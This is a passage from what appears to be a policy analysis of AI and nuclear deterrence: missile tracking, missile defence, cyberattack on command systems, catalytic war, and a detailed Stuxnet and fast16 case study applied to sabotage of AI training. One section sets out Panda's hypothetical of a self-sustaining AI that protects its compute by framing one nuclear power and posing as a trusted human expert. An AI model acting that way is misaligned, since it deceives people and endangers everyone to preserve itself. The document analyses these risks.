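Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. The trucks quickly become harder to hit as the attacker's information about their location ages. Five minutes after a satellite last saw it, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour across open country could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres, which a few nuclear warheads might cover. After half an hour, the area is about 1,260 square kilometres.

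AI can shorten that delay. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them.

*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), an MIT doctoral thesis, modelled the use of satellite radar to track mobile missile launchers. Tracking them this way would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the launchers' owner could frustrate it with countermeasures that are cheap or already available. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated the difficulty because they implicitly assumed that owners would operate their launchers badly. Lalwani mentions dummy launchers and netting over roads as countermeasures.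 In a crisis, the owner could also attack the satellites.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin of Tsinghua University agrees that simple countermeasures could defeat persistent tracking by radar satellites, but notes that the missiles' survival is still not guaranteed because the American arsenal is so large. An attacker with enough warheads can succeed with a less precise search.

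Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI has already made it possible to track targets that used to survive by moving, by combining data from hacked phones, drones, cameras and satellites. He compares this to the phone apps that American car insurers use to follow their customers. From location data alone, an insurer can work out a driver's habits and tell whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. A missile unit has routines too, and its soldiers, guards and fuel suppliers have phones that could reveal them.

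MacDonald's results do not refute Bracken's claim, because the thesis examined radar satellites and Bracken is describing a mixture of sources. But a disarming strike requires the attacker to locate every launcher within the same few minutes, including those whose crews have left their phones behind. Mobile launchers are probably becoming more vulnerable than submarines, but no public evidence shows that anyone can track a whole force of them.

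### Missile defence

A long-range missile flies between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour. In that time, the defender has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the warheads as they travel at some 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict paths faster, recognise decoys better and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But the software would have to learn from data about other countries' missiles, and those countries could stage misleading tests. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's.

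Pimpale believes AI could reverse the cost advantage that attackers have over missile defences. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile $1 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. But if AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, mainly by automating design, testing and paperwork.

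On Pimpale's own figures, a tenfold fall in costs looks difficult. At two American rocket companies, research, development and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI made all of that free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require eliminating most of the cost of production, which includes materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale argues, correctly, that the price of components also includes a good deal of office work, but after a tenfold fall only a tenth of current spending would be left to cover everything else.

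A limited defence could still matter after a first strike. In the earlier example, five of 100 warheads survive on average. If the attacker could then intercept each survivor with 80 per cent probability, each of the original warheads would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the same as if the first strike had been 99 per cent effective and the attacker had no defence. The attacker would escape unharmed 37 per cent of the time.

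A country facing such a defence would have years to respond, since nobody can build thousands of interceptors quickly and in secret. It could add decoys or use weapons that avoid the defence. Russia is developing one such weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

### Cyberattack on command systems

Cyberattack is the hardest of the four threats to assess. The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker that disabled enough of them could prevent or delay retaliation without finding the weapons. AI is already good at discovering flaws in software. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could take over a launch-on-warning system outright, but expects that an attacker could delay it or make its operators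 doubt its output.

Nuclear states protect themselves by keeping several networks that use different software and radio frequencies. Some of these networks may not be digital. These states can also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that the United States is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) argues that modernising this system will take better governance as well as new equipment.

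As with a first strike, the attacker cannot properly test its weapon. Testing malicious code on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a replica can only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly secret system.

Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without orders from the top. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was designed to trigger retaliation if the national leadership had been wiped out. In the example of the blocked launch orders, a backup that worked nine times in ten would cut the chance of no retaliation from 10.5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

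### Whether mutual assured destruction will last

The argument that technology is eroding the nuclear stalemate predates the current wave of AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that states were losing the ability to hide and protect their weapons. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, attributes this loss to more accurate weapons and better remote sensing. In another article, Lieber and Press accepted that the stalemate was real in the later decades of the Cold War, but added that accurate missiles would now allow attacks with almost no fallout, which could make a first strike seem less unthinkable. They concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

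A reply published by the American Physical Society (APS) in 2018 accepted that missiles had become more accurate but doubted that this mattered much. Accurate missiles threaten silos, whose positions are known, but only the United States and Russia keep a large share of their weapons in silos. An accurate missile is no use against a submarine that nobody can find. The argument that the stalemate is eroding therefore rests mostly on sensing, which AI could improve. Rose Gottemoeller (2021) warns that sensors everywhere and the analysis of very large amounts of data could expose even mobile missiles and submarines. She adds that Britain and France have been able to keep small arsenals because they were confident that some of their weapons would survive.

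Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. On the classic view of MAD, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons is pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, a modest improvement in tracking is valuable even if a perfect first strike remains impossible. Winter-Levy treats the choice between these views as a political question, and studies of sensors probably can't settle it.

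Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect countermeasures to keep pace, but they accept that very fast AI progress could leave one side exposed for a time. Better software for analysing existing intelligence would be especially dangerous, because the rival might not know about the improvement. Even then, a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons relying on a system that nobody had tested in war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders did not want to be seen as the aggressor.

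On balance, the evidence favours the view that the stalemate will hold for now. Its survival depends on every nuclear state noticing new threats and responding in time, and small or poor states may be slower to do both.

### Why a mistaken fear can still be dangerous

A state acts on how vulnerable it believes its weapons are, and it may overestimate that vulnerability. Geist and Lohn warned in a RAND report, quoted by Government Executive (2018), that even a modest improvement in AI's ability to piece together the location of missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

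Suppose a government's sensors report an incoming attack. If it launches at once and the warning is false, it has started a nuclear war, a loss of F. If it waits and the warning is true, it loses R, the value of whatever it can no longer use after the attack. Launching is the better choice when the probability that the warning is true is greater than

F / (F + R).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that F is 100. A government that trusts its submarines loses little by waiting, so R might be 5, and it should launch only if it is more than 95 per cent sure. If it fears that AI has exposed the submarines, R might be 50, and the threshold drops to 67 per cent. This drop comes entirely from the government's beliefs, and the submarines may be as safe as ever.

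Fear also leads states to build more weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) explains that a state can offset a rival's better tracking by enlarging its arsenal, so the search for missiles can turn into an arms race. Other precautions make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy's examples are launchers that drive faster to avoid detection and leaders who let junior commanders launch in case a cyberattack cuts off communications. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that beliefs about technological progress can affect how much risk countries accept when they bring AI into nuclear operations.

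A worried state also has a reason to attack a rival's AI project before the project produces anything. Pimpale lists poisoning data and sabotaging training runs among the options for the side that is behind, and warns that they would work only if used early. Exaggerated claims about AI and submarines could therefore lead to the sabotage that MAIM's supporters predict.

### Intruders in a warning system

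Spying on a rival's nuclear communications and preparing to cut them off both begin with breaking into the network and staying there, so a government that discovers an intrusion cannot easily tell which it has found. In peacetime it would probably assume espionage, but in a crisis the same intrusion could look like preparation for a first strike. Officials would then have much less time to investigate than the owner of a failed training run. If they also did not know who was responsible, they would probably suspect the rival they were already confronting.

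American policy raises the stakes by leaving open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, including attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The passage did not name cyberattacks, but one that blinded the warning satellites would fit the description. The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more narrowly to a small range of other attacks with strategic consequences, but the administration still declined to say that nuclear weapons existed only to deter nuclear attack.

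The United States does not appear to have given up the option since. In September, Kimball (2026) was still calling, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, for the major nuclear states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which has long campaigned for such limits.

Keeping the threat of nuclear retaliation may deter the most dangerous kind of cyberattack because the penalty is so large. But the threat is hard to believe when the culprit is uncertain, because a president might start a nuclear war with an innocent country. An intruder that expects its identity to remain in doubt has less to fear from the policy than a country that might be framed.

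AI could also affect how officials interpret the evidence. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Kimball also warns of AI-assisted conventional attacks that hit nuclear-related sites, and says India attacked such infrastructure during its war with Pakistan in 2025. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into both conventional forces and nuclear command. Scharre and Depp, however, write that in the American military, nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some of that work is still relevant to nuclear risk, because an analyst who uses AI to assess a rival's troop movements may also be assessing its missile launchers.

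### Catalytic war and a third party that is not human

During the Cold War, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. None occurred, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI makes such a war more plausible, because it gives small states and non-state groups cheaper ways to deceive a nuclear power. They could use AI to attack early-warning satellites and radars, or to spread false information in a crisis, when leaders overloaded with information tend to make quick, intuitive judgements.

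Johnson's main example did not require AI. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The crude fake had fooled a senior minister, but it led only to an angry tweet, and the matter ended when Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious. A third party would have a better chance of starting a war if the two countries were already close to one and the false report matched what their own sensors showed.

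In Johnson's account, people use AI to cause the war. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda suggests that the third party could instead be an AI system acting for itself. Such a system would earn enough money to pay for its own computing, so it could keep running without human help. It could cause a nuclear war without intending to and without any contact with nuclear weapons. In one scenario, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate advanced AI and computing power, and their efforts begin to affect the computers the system depends on. The system might then carry out a cyberattack on one country and try to blame the other, because a crisis between the two would be useful to it.

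In another of Panda's scenarios, the system poses online as a human expert on one country's missiles. Journalists and a rival's intelligence service come to trust the account because it has never been wrong. During a crisis, it publishes invented evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the rival raises its alert level.

Panda thinks self-sustaining AI is getting closer, which means the threat does not yet exist in the form described. Some of the scenarios also depend on surprisingly careless victims. Panda acknowledges that the false expert would be less effective if the rival had comparable AI to check the account's claims. A human sponsor could also carry out another of the suggestions, hiring militias to start fighting on a disputed border.

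Attribution would be harder if the culprit were an AI system. Investigators often ask who gained from an attack, but they might not suspect an AI or know what its goals were. Panda notes that even if they identified the AI as the culprit, frightened officials might conclude that their adversary was controlling it. Officials also couldn't threaten it with retaliation as they would a state, because it has no cities or population to lose. At best, they could cut off its money and computers, if they could find them.

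The main international safeguard so far is a promise that humans will control nuclear weapons. China publicly agreed to this with the United States in November 2024, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The promise guards against a machine launching missiles by itself, but it does much less in Johnson's and Panda's scenarios, where deceived people make the decision. Kimball also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would help more because officials would have time to check. Pakistan had that time in 2016, when nobody there had to decide within minutes whether the report from Israel was true.

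## The Stuxnet case

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of governments covertly using malware to damage a rival's strategic programme. It ran inside Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz for almost three years before anyone outside the operation identified it. Sixteen years after it entered the plant, journalists were still publishing new accounts of how it got there.

### The target at Natanz

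In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed that Iran had a secret nuclear programme, including a plant at Natanz for enriching uranium. Enrichment means spinning uranium gas in centrifuges to concentrate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, but the same machines can enrich it further to make material for a bomb. Iran suspended the programme in November 2004 while it negotiated with the European Union. The talks stalled in August 2005, and Iran announced that it would start enriching uranium at Natanz.

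The IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz were well suited to covert sabotage. They followed a European design from around 1970, as Baezner and Robin (2018) explain in *Stuxnet*, and were so fragile that a sudden change of speed could break them. They also often broke without sabotage, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* A saboteur could therefore break more of them without arousing suspicion, as long as the total did not rise too far.

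Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes Stuxnet's aim as gradual damage that engineers could not explain, which would slow enrichment and allow time to bring Iran back to negotiations. The sponsors made no public threat to sabotage the plant, so Stuxnet did not test deterrence as MAIM would.

### From the first plans to delivery

Planning for Stuxnet had begun by 2004, but the earliest known technical trace of the code dates from November 2005, when somebody registered the internet domains it would later use to communicate. Early in 2006 the developers tested the sabotage in the United States. President George W. Bush saw the results and authorised the operation. The code entered Natanz in the autumn of 2007.

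Estimates of Stuxnet's cost differ by a factor of about a thousand. Baezner and Robin cite specialists who thought that five to ten programmers must have worked full-time for at least six months. Ten programmers on $200,000 a year would cost $1 million over six months. But a source told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, had put the cost at between $1 billion and $2 billion. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* notes that two well-known security researchers doubted this figure. Part of the gap may arise because the programmers' salaries would not cover spying on the plant, testing the code on real equipment or recruiting someone to carry it in.

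The operation needed a courier because Iran kept the plant's network separate from the internet. Zetter and Modderkolk (2019), in *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran*, reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad had asked the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, for help in 2004. The AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer, who got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) adds that the AIVD first set up a company that aroused Iranian suspicion and never got in. A second company, which offered to install equipment, gained access. Over several visits, the engineer collected details of the control systems, and the developers used this information to adapt the code. The engineer returned around September 2007 with the code on a USB stick.

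In January 2024 de Volkskrant published a different account, which named the courier as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai and had married an Iranian. One of its sources said the code arrived on a water pump he installed. Ralph Langner, a security researcher who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". SecurityWeek could not establish whether the code arrived by USB stick, pump or both. Van Sabben died in a motorcycle accident two weeks after the attack and may not have known what he was carrying. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* quotes the researcher Wouter Scherpenisse, who thinks it is not even certain that the AIVD actively took part.

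In both accounts, a person recruited by Dutch intelligence carried the code in. Both depend heavily on unnamed sources, so the courier's identity remains much less certain than anything about the code.

### Damage behind normal readings

Stuxnet searched each computer it infected for the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. It then looked for equipment arranged in groups of 164. Iran had arranged the Natanz centrifuges in groups of that size, called cascades, in which gas passes from one machine to the next.

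*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the oldest known version of Stuxnet was at large by November 2007 and closed valves within the enrichment system, which could seriously damage the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) describes an attack on six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The attack isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of those six cascades, or 660 machines, which was 22 per cent of the section. The institute could not explain why the attackers spared the other 12 cascades, but thought the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

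Later versions changed the speed of the centrifuges' rotors instead. Langner (2011) recounts a finding from the previous November that the code fed the plant's legitimate control program readings it had recorded earlier, so the program received no sign that anything was wrong. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) likewise concluded that the code was meant to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the operators. Operators who saw a broken centrifuge and normal readings would naturally suspect a fault in the centrifuge.

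The later versions also spread far more aggressively. The first had spread only through infected project files for the Siemens software, whereas later versions exploited four software flaws unknown to the manufacturers. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reported that researchers had traced 12,000 infections to attacks on five Iranian organisations between June 2009 and May 2010. The researchers could follow the worm's path because each copy recorded details of the computer it infected. The exploits gave the code more ways to enter and leave the plant, and it eventually reached computers in many other countries.

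### Discovery in 2010

In June 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, received a sample of Stuxnet from a computer in Iran that kept restarting. The company announced the discovery on 12 July. Investigators at first thought Stuxnet was a tool for industrial espionage. In August the security company Symantec concluded that its purpose was sabotage, and found that about 60 per cent of the infected computers were in Iran.

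The sabotage stayed hidden until the worm's spread exposed it. The attackers might have kept it secret longer with the less infectious version, but they presumably changed that version because they wanted better access than it provided. Anyone who tried to sabotage an AI company with many sites and suppliers would also have to choose between reach and secrecy.

### About a thousand centrifuges

The usual estimate of the damage comes from regular counts of the centrifuges at Natanz by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the number rose steadily to a peak of 8,692 in November 2009, and that Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them by February 2010. That is about 11.5 per cent of the peak, or about 11 per cent of the rounded figure of 9,000 used in other reports.

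Nobody outside Iran saw Stuxnet break a centrifuge. Albright and colleagues inferred the cause from the number of breakages, which was higher than they expected even for the IR-1, and from other clues. One was a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, that "Westerners" had sent a virus to Iran's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz* dates this remark to November 2010, so Salehi meant roughly the summer of 2009, which is also when the recorded infections of Iranian organisations began.

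In 2019 The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* gave a higher total of about 2,000 centrifuges. Albright's institute had estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke in routine operation, in addition to the 1,000 it attributed to Stuxnet. But if the early version of Stuxnet worked as the institute later described, some of the "routine" breakages may also have been sabotage. Outsiders cannot tell them apart because the attackers designed the sabotage to look like routine failure.

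### The dispute over delay

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran range from no delay to five years or more. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested the higher figure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* Albright's institute took a middle position in early 2011, writing in a passage quoted by Iran Times that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

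*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, found from IAEA data that the plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. "Perhaps growth could have occurred at an even faster rate," Barzashka wrote, "but it is evident that there was no setback during that period." The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

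A rough calculation shows how Iran could have lost a tenth of its centrifuges with little effect on production. In the year before October 2011, it made about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month with 5,860 centrifuges, or about 26 grams per machine. If 1,000 machines had stood idle for six months, Iran would have lost about 150 kilograms, or one month's production. It would have lost more if its engineers had also run the remaining machines more cautiously or spent months looking for a fault that did not exist.

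Measuring the delay requires knowing what Iran would have done without Stuxnet, because output can rise even while sabotage holds it back. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) found that monthly production had risen over the past year but that Iran had needed disproportionately more centrifuges. The lower output per centrifuge might have been a lasting effect of sabotage or a normal result of running an old design at scale.

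It is also unclear how many centrifuges Iran could have built. Albright's institute thought Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had deployed 9,000 and lost 1,000 to routine breakage, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing 1,000 wrecked centrifuges would have used between a fifth and a half of that reserve. The loss mattered much more than the production figures suggest if Iran was close to its limit, but less if it could get more materials or had never planned to expand quickly.

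Barzashka goes further, arguing that Stuxnet may have been "of net benefit to Iran" if the government wanted a bomb. On this account, the attack led Iran to protect its plants better, while the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the programme had suffered a serious setback. Baezner and Robin see the same relaxation as good because it lowered tension when Israel was ready to attack. The two views differ mainly over what Iran and its opponents did with the time. Others believe they used it to move towards the 2015 nuclear agreement, but nobody can prove this.

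The inspection data fit a several-month disruption to centrifuge installation much better than a several-year delay to a bomb. They do not support Barzashka's stronger claim of a net benefit, which depends on how foreign governments would have behaved if they had been more worried.

### How investigators settled on the United States and Israel

The code's size, its use of four previously unknown software flaws and its certificates stolen from two technology companies suggested to analysts that it had a well-funded sponsor. It also matched the 164-centrifuge cascades at Natanz, which suggested that the plant was the target. The developers clearly had detailed knowledge of the plant and somewhere to test their work. Few organisations other than governments fit that description, and the United States and Israel had the clearest motive.

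None of this showed who had ordered the attack. Symantec's researchers thought the code contained signs of Israeli involvement, but those signs could have been coincidences or another country's attempt to frame Israel.

The rest of the evidence came from people who talked to journalists. In January 2011 William Broad, John Markoff and David Sanger reported in the New York Times that Israel had tested the worm. In June 2012 Sanger reported that President Obama had sped up a wave of cyberattacks on Iran, part of an American and Israeli operation code-named Olympic Games. The political scientist Jon Lindsay calls this investigation path-breaking and uses it alongside the technical reports and inspection data.

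| Event | Date | Time since the code entered Natanz |
|---|---|---|
| The code enters the plant | Around September 2007 | – |
| VirusBlokAda finds it | June 2010 | 2 years 9 months |
| Symantec identifies it as sabotage | August 2010 | 2 years 11 months |
| Iranian officials blame Western countries | September 2010 | 3 years |
| Albright's institute matches it to the Natanz centrifuges | December 2010 | 3 years 3 months |
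| Sanger describes Olympic Games | June 2012 | 4 years 9 months |
| Zetter and Modderkolk report a courier recruited by the Dutch | September 2019 | 12 years |
| De Volkskrant names van Sabben | January 2024 | 16 years 4 months |

Iran blamed the West about three months after Stuxnet was discovered, and the public got a detailed account from insiders after two years, in Sanger's report. Blagden's argument that an attacker's interests reveal its identity works well here, because few states both feared an Iranian bomb and had the skill to build Stuxnet. But Iran could not reason this way until someone found the code, which took longer than the two years between the discovery and Sanger's report.

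Neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged building Stuxnet. When de Volkskrant asked former CIA director Michael Hayden whether the malware had been delivered in a water pump, he would not confirm it because the information was still classified. This silence is useful because it leaves Iran with no admission to respond to.

### What Iran believed and did

During the sabotage, Iran blamed its own parts and staff and fired nuclear scientists it needed to repair the centrifuges, so the attack did more harm than the physical damage alone.

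After the discovery, Iranian officials released information slowly. In September 2010 they admitted that a virus had infected employees' personal computers at the Bushehr nuclear power station, and accused Western countries. In November the IAEA reported that enrichment at Natanz had stopped. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was the cause. Later writers assumed that Iran had been clearing the code out of the plant. Iran then publicly acknowledged that its enemies had caused problems "for a limited number of our centrifuges". *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, describes even this modest admission as out of character for a government that usually revealed little about its nuclear work.

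Discovery ended Stuxnet's usefulness as a hidden weapon. But it also made Iran readier to suspect sabotage, and Zero Day says this suspicion extended to any glitch. Iran's engineers would therefore have spent more time on ordinary faults, so the attackers kept some of the benefit without doing anything more.

Blagden regards Iranian cyberattacks on Saudi Arabia and the United States as part of the retaliation for Stuxnet. In August 2012, malicious code wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and from September attackers repeatedly flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic. The groups that claimed responsibility gave other reasons for both attacks. The evidence of retaliation is fairly good for the bank attacks. In an April 2013 memo that later leaked, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that intercepted communications indicated they were a response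 to Western action against Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over these attacks. The Aramco attack is harder to link to Stuxnet because Saudi Arabia had no known part in the operation, and a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012 had given Iran a more recent grievance.

These attacks, if they were retaliation, came two years after Iran learned of Stuxnet and did not affect the American or Israeli nuclear programmes. They were costly and embarrassing, but they probably did Stuxnet's sponsors far less harm than an Iranian bomb would have.

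### Older sabotage code found in 2026

In April 2026 researchers described another piece of sabotage code from the same period. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) traces it to 2005 and shows that it altered the results of very precise calculations. SentinelOne could not tell which calculations the attackers were targeting, but Symantec's researchers identified them the following month.

Symantec's *Fast16* explains that the code interfered with two commercial programs that engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. It acted only during simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material reached the density of uranium compressed in an implosion bomb. It then replaced some of the program's output, including the pressure, with lower values. An engineer could have concluded that a workable bomb design had failed, and spent months correcting it.

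It is unclear how well this fooled anyone. David Albright, whose institute advised Symantec, told Zero Day that changes of 1 to 5 per cent would probably have looked normal. Symantec found that the code could reduce some values much further, and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies. It also found that the attackers had added support for an older version of one program after supporting a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, leading the attackers to support it too. If so, the attackers knew a great deal about what was happening inside the laboratory.

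SentinelOne says fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Zero Day disputes this because Stuxnet was already under development in 2005, though researchers did not find it until 2010. The two look more like parts of one campaign if the same governments were behind them, but the evidence for that is indirect. An NSA tool leaked in 2017 contained an instruction for the agency's hackers to ignore fast16 if they came across it: "Nothing to see here – carry on". This suggests that the agency or an ally had written fast16. Albright thinks Iran was the target but cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, although Albright believes some computer simulation continued.

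Someone uploaded fast16 to VirusTotal, a public malware-checking service, in October 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found it there in 2019 but could not decipher it until he and a colleague turned to AI years later. By the time anyone publicly explained what the code did, more than 20 years had passed since it was written. Stuxnet may therefore be a misleading guide to how long sabotage stays hidden, since analysts can study only operations that have been discovered.

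### Whether Stuxnet favoured the strong

Lindsay argues that the facts of Stuxnet support the opposite of what he calls the "Cyber Revolution" thesis. This thesis holds that the internet gives weaker actors an advantage, that attacking is becoming easier and defending harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. It underlies many people's view of Stuxnet as the start of an age in which weak states, or even criminals, could anonymously attack strong states.

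The attackers were two of the world's most capable military powers, and their target was much weaker. They needed years of preparation, a test site and a human agent to slow down one plant for a while. Iran could not have done the same to an American nuclear plant. The feared wave of imitations had not come by 2017, when Baezner and Robin wrote that they knew of no modified version of Stuxnet found since 2010. Even if the operation cost far less than Hayden's reported billions, most states could not have done the intelligence work.

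Lindsay also argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. An open attack on Natanz in 2007 could have led to a regional war, so the United States and Israel had a reason to choose covert sabotage instead. The stability-instability paradox follows the same logic. By 2026, however, the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

Lindsay's case is weaker on anonymity. The attackers operated for almost three years without giving Iran a reason to retaliate, and secrecy was a large part of why the operation was worth attempting. Stuxnet suggests that anonymity can protect an attacker very well, but that only a few states could exploit it in an operation this demanding. AI may enlarge that group by making code easier to write, though it would do less to help attackers place an agent inside an isolated plant.

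### From centrifuges to AI data centres

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran implies that Stuxnet is the precedent for MAIM. If so, it is not an encouraging one, because Iran continued to enrich uranium after the sabotage and after learning about it. In terms of the earlier race example, Iran still had an outcome worth pursuing after the sabotage. The two cases also differ in several ways, some of which favour the saboteur of an AI project and some its owner.

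The simplest difference is how easily the hardware can be replaced. Natanz had one kind of fragile machine, which Iran had to build itself from scarce materials. An American AI company can buy or rent more chips, and can often reassign other computers to the damaged project. A Chinese company facing export controls is closer to Iran's position, since it may struggle to replace what it loses.

Suppose sabotage destroys 11 per cent of a company's chips, about the share of centrifuges that Iran lost, just before a training run that should take 100 days. If the company has no spares and the work slows in proportion, the run will take about 112 days. A rival that hoped to prevent superintelligence would have delayed the run by about 12 days and revealed that it had a way into the data centre.

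Saved copies of the model make a bigger difference. A broken centrifuge is gone, but engineers who save a copy of the model every day during training can go back to the last good one. The damage therefore depends on how long the sabotage stays hidden rather than on how much it breaks. If someone corrupts the run on day 40 and the engineers notice on day 45, they lose five days of work. If they notice on day 90, they lose 50, and if they cannot tell when the interference began, they may have to start again and lose all 90.

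fast16 may be a better model than Stuxnet for attacks on AI. It made computers' results untrustworthy without harming the machines. SentinelOne points out that engineers could have foiled it by repeating their calculations on a separate system, which is presumably why its makers built it to spread to every computer on the same network. An AI company could rerun small parts of its training on isolated machines and compare the results. Repeating an entire run would roughly double the cost, so an attacker might still tamper undetected with the parts that nobody checks.

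An attacker targeting an AI company would also need more current intelligence than Stuxnet's developers did, because the company changes its training software constantly. Iran had built its cascades to a fixed pattern, so code that recognised the pattern in 2007 could still recognise it in 2010. The fast16 code had to support up to ten versions of two commercial programs, apparently over several years, but an AI company's private code could go through that many versions in a month. To keep up, a saboteur would probably need a source on the staff or lasting access to the company's network.

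Defenders now have better tools, including the kind of AI that helped to decipher fast16, but they first have to suspect that something is wrong. The engineers at Natanz could see that their machines were breaking, and they still looked for the cause in the wrong place. A sabotaged AI model might work reasonably well and only fall short of expectations, and nobody knows exactly how good the next model should be.

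## How cyberattacks are traced and where tracing has failed

In 1998 American officials discovered that intruders were copying files from the Defense Department, NASA, universities and defence contractors. The stolen material ranged from helmet designs to atmospheric data, and the investigation initially overwhelmed the FBI. The Defense Department joined the investigation early in 1999. Its analysts combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and reviewed overhead photographs of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible.

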